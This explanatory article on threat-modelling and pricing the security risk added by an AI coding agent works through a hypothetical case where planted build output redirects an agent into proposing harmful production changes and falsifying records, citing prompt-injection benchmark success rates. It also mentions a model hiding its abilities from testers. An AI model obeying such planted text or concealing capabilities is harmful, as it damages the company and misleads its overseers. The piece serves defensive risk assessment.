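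Restricting access to a powerful model can make exposure more important. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, most attackers could not use it directly. An intruder who redirected an agent at one of those organizations might be able to use a better model than any they could get elsewhere. If the agent runs on a widely available model, it adds little skill, because the intruder can usually run their own agent, but if the model is restricted, the agent's skill could be a large part of what the intruder gains.

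## How can a team model and calculate what the agent adds?

To measure the risk an agent adds, a team has to work out how an attacker could get from a starting position to harm, both with the agent and without it. Security engineers call the search for these routes threat modelling. Most threat modelling methods don't give the probability of an attack or the loss it would cause, so the team has to estimate those separately.

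A hypothetical software company uses a build server to compile and test its developers' code. An attacker is running code in one build job, perhaps through an infected library. On another machine, a developer's coding agent reads the job's output and can propose changes to production, the live software that customers use. The company wants to know how much the agent adds to the risk of a harmful production change.

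### Tampering, repudiation and elevation of privilege

In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) gave Microsoft's developers six kinds of threat to look for: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The list is known by its initials, STRIDE, and MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools* still describes it as widely recognized.

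Tampering means changing data without permission. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition includes getting a trusted program to change data improperly, which fairly describes what an attacker does with a redirected agent. Repudiation means doing something forbidden and being able to deny it because nobody can trace it. Tampering with a log can make repudiation possible, so one attack may involve both.

Elevation of privilege originally meant that an ordinary user gained privileged access, usually enough to take over the whole system. A later chart by Microsoft's Adam Shostack defines it more broadly, as gaining "capabilities without proper authorization". This definition suits agents better, because an attacker can get something valuable from an agent without becoming an administrator.

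*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, explains how to apply STRIDE. A team draws a diagram of its programs, stored data, data flows and outside parties, and marks the boundaries between what it trusts and what it doesn't. It then checks each element for the threats that apply to it. In the invented company, build output crosses a boundary on its way to the developer's machine. The attacker could tamper with that output to use the agent's right to propose changes. The change would carry the developer's name, which would help the attacker deny responsibility.

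Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that threats often appear only when systems are joined, even if each part is safe separately, but they advise readers not to get too caught up in tracing follow-up consequences. That advice is sensible for a product team with a long list of threats to fix, but a capability conversion is itself a follow-up consequence. A team that recorded only "someone could tamper with build output" would probably rate the threat as minor.

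The checklist has a similar gap for records. It lists tampering, but not repudiation, as a threat to stored data. An analyst who followed it literally could note that someone might alter a log but miss that this would hide who made a change.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept a file of statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which the user had no permission to change. The billing file was in the compiler's directory, so the compiler was able to write over it.

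Hardy could not find a faulty line in the code that wrote the output. He blamed the fact that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and could not specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred that the user give the compiler a token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user can't hand over a token they don't have. He calls these tokens capabilities, a narrower meaning than in "attacker capability".

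The agent in the invented company is in much the same position as the compiler, because it takes text from the build job and acts with the developer's rights. A programmer could rewrite a compiler to use the right authority for each file, but a language model has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. The harness therefore has to limit the agent's authority, for instance by letting it comment on a failed build but requiring the developer's permission before it proposes a production change.

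The trick worked only because the compiler had authority that the user lacked. If the user could already have changed the billing file, tricking the compiler would have gained them nothing.

### Linking the steps

*A Requires/Provides Model for Computer Attacks* (Templeton and Levitt, 2000) proposes a way to trace follow-up consequences. It describes an attack as a set of steps, each of which requires some capabilities and provides others. Two steps connect when one provides what the other requires. An analyst doesn't have to think of every complete attack in advance, because any step can replace another that provides the same capability.

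The invented company's steps might look like this.

| Step | Requires | Provides | Involves the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the compiled program | Code in the build job | An altered program awaiting release | No |
| Get the altered program released | An altered program awaiting release | A harmful production change | No |
| Write misleading build output | Code in the build job | Misleading text in the output | No |
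| Redirect the agent | Misleading text in the output | Use of the agent's right to propose changes, and influence over its summary | Yes |
| Get the agent's proposal approved | Use of that right, and influence over the summary | A harmful production change | Yes |

The team can then compare what the attacker can reach with and without the agent.

1. List the capabilities the attacker starts with. Here there is only one, code in the build job.
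2. Find every step whose requirements are all on the list, and add what those steps provide.
3. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.
4. Start again from the same capabilities, leaving out the steps that involve the agent.
5. Compare the two final lists.

If $C_k$ is the list after round $k$, and $T$ is the set of available steps, each round calculates

$$C_{k+1}=C_k\cup\bigcup_{t\in T,\;\mathrm{req}(t)\subseteq C_k}\mathrm{prov}(t).$$

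The final list without the agent is $H_0$, the final list with it is $H_1$, and the gain is $G = H_1 \setminus H_0$, as in triage.

In the invented company, $G$ contains both use of the agent's right to propose changes and influence over the agent's summary. It doesn't contain a harmful production change, because the attacker might also cause one by altering the compiled program. A triage team that looked only for new end results would therefore find none, even though the agent provides a second route to the same harm and could make it much more likely. The team needs probabilities to measure that increase.

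The procedure also assumes that an attacker never loses a capability, but defenders can revoke keys and shut down servers. It can find only routes made of steps that someone has listed. The list should include permitted actions as well as flaws, since OpenAI's agents built their message board on a server they were allowed to write to.

Engineers can draw the same steps as an attack graph. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) says that attack graphs can show an intruder moving through a network in many steps, but that they become unwieldy for large systems and often rely on strong assumptions that the steps are independent.

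### What OWASP and MITRE ATLAS add

A team can start its list of steps from the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for agents, which includes goal hijacking, code execution, poisoned memory and context, and exploitation of people's trust in agents. In the invented company, redirecting the agent is a goal hijack, and getting a manager to approve the agent's proposal exploits trust. The team still has to decide what each step requires and provides in its own system.

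OWASP also recommends "least agency", which the security company Aikido explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, limited tasks. If the invented company's agent had no right to propose production changes, an attacker who redirected it would gain much less and could get no further through it.

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is closer to a list of steps. *Updates* (2025) lists techniques that MITRE added that October, including taking credentials from an agent's configuration, finding out which tools it has, and using those tools to send data out. Another is discovering what activates an agent. That would help the attacker in the build job, who may not know whether any agent reads the output. Zenity, which sells security for agents, helped MITRE adapt the techniques from Zenity's research.

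In February, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and identified "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. Stopping one of these techniques can block several attack paths at once. In May, MITRE (2026) described guidance and initial code for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. Teams could use such tools to test how often an attack works on their own agents instead of guessing.

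Research covers some of these steps much better than others. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that attacked agents and released materials such as code, along with 11 security benchmarks. Most of this evidence covered prompts, memory and tools, usually with a single agent, and much less of it covered interactions between people and agents. So the invented company would probably find better evidence on whether its agent follows planted text than on whether a manager approves the result.

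### A worked example

Suppose the attacker in the build job has a 2% chance of causing a harmful production change without the agent, and the change would cost the company $1 million. The expected loss is

$$0.02 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$20{,}000.$$

Now suppose the agent provides an independent route that works 10% of the time. The CARI experiments showed that an attacker who controls only a service's output can redirect an agent on another machine, so a route like this is realistic, but the 10% is invented like the other figures. The attacker fails only if both routes fail, so the chance of harm becomes

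$$1-(1-0.02)(1-0.10)=0.118.$$

The expected loss is now $118,000, and the agent's marginal contribution is $98,000.

That comparison suits a company that would have no automatic system in the agent's place. If it would otherwise use an ordinary script with the same credentials, the script belongs in the baseline. An attacker might be able to abuse the script too, say with a 5% chance of success.

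| Situation | Chance of harm | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent nor script | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 |
| Script | 6.9% | $1 million | $69,000 |
| Agent | 11.8% | $1 million | $118,000 |
| Agent, with false records | 11.8% | $1.5 million | $177,000 |

Compared with the script, the agent adds $49,000. The other $49,000 comes from giving any automatic system these credentials.

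The last row assumes that the attacker also uses the agent to falsify records, which delays discovery of the harmful change and raises the loss by half. It applies the higher loss to every successful attack, including one through the altered program. If the false records raised the loss only when the agent's route succeeded, the expected loss would be $168,000.

The marginal risk falls to nearly zero if the attacker already has the agent's credentials and can do everything the agent can. The company still faces a serious risk, but removing the agent would hardly reduce it if the attacker kept those credentials.

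All these figures are for an attacker who is already in the build job. They are the right figures for judging a flaw in the agent, but a company planning its budget also needs to know how often attackers get that far. If the chance is 5% a year, the agent's $98,000 becomes $4,900 a year.

### Where the 10% could come from

The company could split the agent's route into stages. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer asks the agent to look at the affected build, a 50% chance that the agent then follows the attacker's text, and a 40% chance that someone approves the change. Multiplying the three gives a 10% chance that all of the stages happen.

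Benchmarks can help with the middle stage. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ran 128 test cases on 14 combinations of model and harness. Each case gave the agent a legitimate task and placed hostile instructions in something it had to process, such as an email, a setup guide or an extension. The attack success rate ranged from 12.6% to 80.9% across the combinations.

The rates apply only to the kind of attacker Bai and colleagues assume, one who can supply content but can't directly use the agent's trusted tools, change protected state such as its stored policies, or act on outside systems. An attacker who could change a stored policy directly wouldn't need the agent to do it, so finding the policy altered in a test wouldn't show what the agent had contributed. Excluding attackers with that access ensured that any harm in a test came through the agent.

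The hypothetical attacker fits this assumption because his code runs on the build server and he can only supply text to the agent. If his code ran on the developer's machine, he might be able to rewrite the agent's settings himself, and the company would need a different test.

With the other stages unchanged, results from HarnessRisk would alter the example as follows.

| Model and harness | Attack success in the benchmark | Chance that the agent's route works | Added expected loss |
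|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 in Nanobot | 12.6% | 2.5% | $25,000 |
| GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw | 54.7% | 10.9% | $107,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 in OpenClaw | 80.9% | 16.2% | $159,000 |

Changing only GLM-5.2's harness more than quadruples the agent's contribution, so the company should test the combination of model and harness it plans to use. These dollar figures are only illustrations, because the benchmark used simulated services and included many kinds of attack unrelated to build output.

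The agent's warnings may protect the company less than it hopes. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 54.7%. Both happened in at least 46.9% of runs.

### Nine models of cyber risk

Benchmarks don't cover everything a company needs to estimate, so experts have to fill the gaps. In December 2025, researchers led by the AI risk organization SaferAI published two papers on how to do this for attackers who use AI. The methodology paper describes six steps. The researchers choose scenarios, model each one, and estimate the risk without AI. They then select benchmarks that indicate how much AI might help, ask experts to translate the benchmark results into changes in the model, and combine the estimates by simulation.

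Each model has four factors: the number of attackers $N$, the attempts each makes per year $A$, the probability that an attempt succeeds $P$, and the damage from each success $D$. In simplified form, the expected annual loss is

$$R = N \times A \times P \times D.$$

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. The scenarios range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by governments, and include data theft with purchased passwords, the sale of access to hacked networks, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

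The researchers divided the probability of success into stages taken from ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of attackers' methods. They had considered modelling a typical network in detail but decided that no single network would represent the rest and that experts would have to estimate too many numbers. The general stages also need updating as ATT&CK changes. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April version split one of the 14 stages the researchers had used into two, and the October version added techniques that involve AI.

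Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They gave estimates separately, discussed them, and then revised them. This took a lot of work, because each expert provided about 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five cybersecurity specialists.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI multiplied the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Multiplying estimates compounds their differences, which helps explain how the gap could get so large. If one group's estimates of two quantities are each 70% lower than the other's,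 their product is 9% as large, an 11-fold difference.

Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They argue that publishing numbers is still useful because it lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

With AI as capable as the best models of late 2025, the estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might mislead these attackers or slow them down. But the researchers also found that part of the fall was statistical. Some baseline estimates had wide, lopsided ranges, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average. A company that estimates its own marginal risk should use the same people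 and the same method for the estimates with and without AI, or it may measure a difference between methods instead.

These models measure uplift, but the invented company could use the same four factors to measure exposure by changing only whether it runs an agent. It might find that the agent affects more than the chance of success. If attackers learned that agents read build output, for example, more of them might try to get into build jobs. Suppose this raised the yearly chance of a break-in from 5% to 8%. The agent's contribution would then be

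$$0.08 \times \$118{,}000 - 0.05 \times \$20{,}000 = \$8{,}440$$

a year, instead of $4,900.

Murray and colleagues' method of dividing an increase among its causes is also useful for false records. In the worked example, the agent with false records adds $157,000 compared with no agent. If the company first counts the higher chance of harm and then the higher loss, false records account for $59,000 of this. If it reverses the order, they account for only $10,000. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing logarithms of the factors, which turns multiplication into addition. The chance of harm rose 5.9-fold and the loss 1.5-fold, so false records account for

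$$\frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 5.9+\ln 1.5}\approx 19\%$$

of the increase, whichever the company counts first.

### When routes and steps depend on one another

The worked example assumed that the two routes were independent. In practice, both might have to pass the same final release check. Suppose the check misses harmful changes 20% of the time, and when it misses one kind it misses the other too. If the altered program reaches the check 10% of the time and the agent's proposal reaches it 50% of the time, each route has the same overall chance as before. But the combined chance is

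$$0.20 \times \bigl(1-(1-0.10)(1-0.50)\bigr)=0.11,$$

instead of 11.8%, and the agent adds $90,000 instead of $98,000. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues recommends this approach, in which the analyst calculates a shared step once instead of combining the totals for each route.

Here the dependence makes little difference. As long as trying one route doesn't make the other less likely to work, the combined chance must be between 10% and 12%, so the agent adds between $80,000 and $100,000. Dependence matters much more if the attacker already has a good alternative. If each route worked half the time, the agent could add between 0 and 50 percentage points.

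Dependence between steps can also matter a lot within one route. Two steps that each succeed 10% of the time have a 1% chance of both succeeding if they are independent, but up to 10% if they tend to succeed together. This could easily happen with an agent, because false build output that convinces the agent may also lead it to write a summary that convinces the manager. The company should therefore estimate how often a manager approves a change after the attacker has misled the agent, not how often managers approve changes in general. Murray and colleagues similarly ask experts to assume that the previous stage has succeeded.

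A single error can also affect many estimates. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model hides them, every estimate based on those tests may be too low, and adding more scenarios wouldn't correct this. Murray and colleagues expect that uncertainty about this error would outweigh any other factor if they included it in their models.

### When a ranking is safer than a figure

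Most companies will have to guess some of the inputs. Uplift trials can help estimate how much a model improves an attacker's skill, and records of past incidents can help estimate losses, but neither is likely to match a particular company's situation. If the invented company thinks the agent's route could work 2% to 30% of the time and the loss could be $300,000 to $3 million, the agent could add between $6,000 and $880,000, so reporting $98,000 without that range would be misleading.

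Expert review can catch some mistakes. Murray and colleagues gave one expert 12 probabilities to review, three of them deliberately falsified, and he objected to all three. In the ransomware study, however, one expert gave an estimate one third of the baseline, apparently without considering it. Their method may also underestimate total risk when rare attacks cause extreme losses, so they recommend modelling those separately.

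A ranking can survive a lot of this uncertainty. If the agent's route works with probability $s$ and the script's with probability $c$, and either would be added to another route that works with probability $b$, their contributions are

$$s(1-b)L \quad\text{and}\quad c(1-b)L.$$

The agent adds more than the script whenever $s$ is greater than $c$, whatever $b$ and $L$ are, unless the other route always works. The company can therefore decide which design is safer without knowing its potential loss, provided the loss is the same for both. False records could make the losses differ. An agent's route that works 4% of the time and causes a $1.5 million loss is worse than a script's route that works 5% of the time and causes a $1 million loss.

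To decide whether a fix is worth its cost, the company needs more than a ranking, but it may not need an exact figure. Suppose closing the agent's route for a year costs $40,000, an attacker is already in the build job, and a successful attack would lose the company $1 million. The fix is then worthwhile if the route works more than about 4% of the time, and judging whether the chance is above 4% is easier than estimating it precisely. If the company instead puts the chance of a break-in at 5% a year, the threshold rises to about 82%. The company would then learn more from studying how attackers get into its build server than from refining its estimate of how often the agent's route works.
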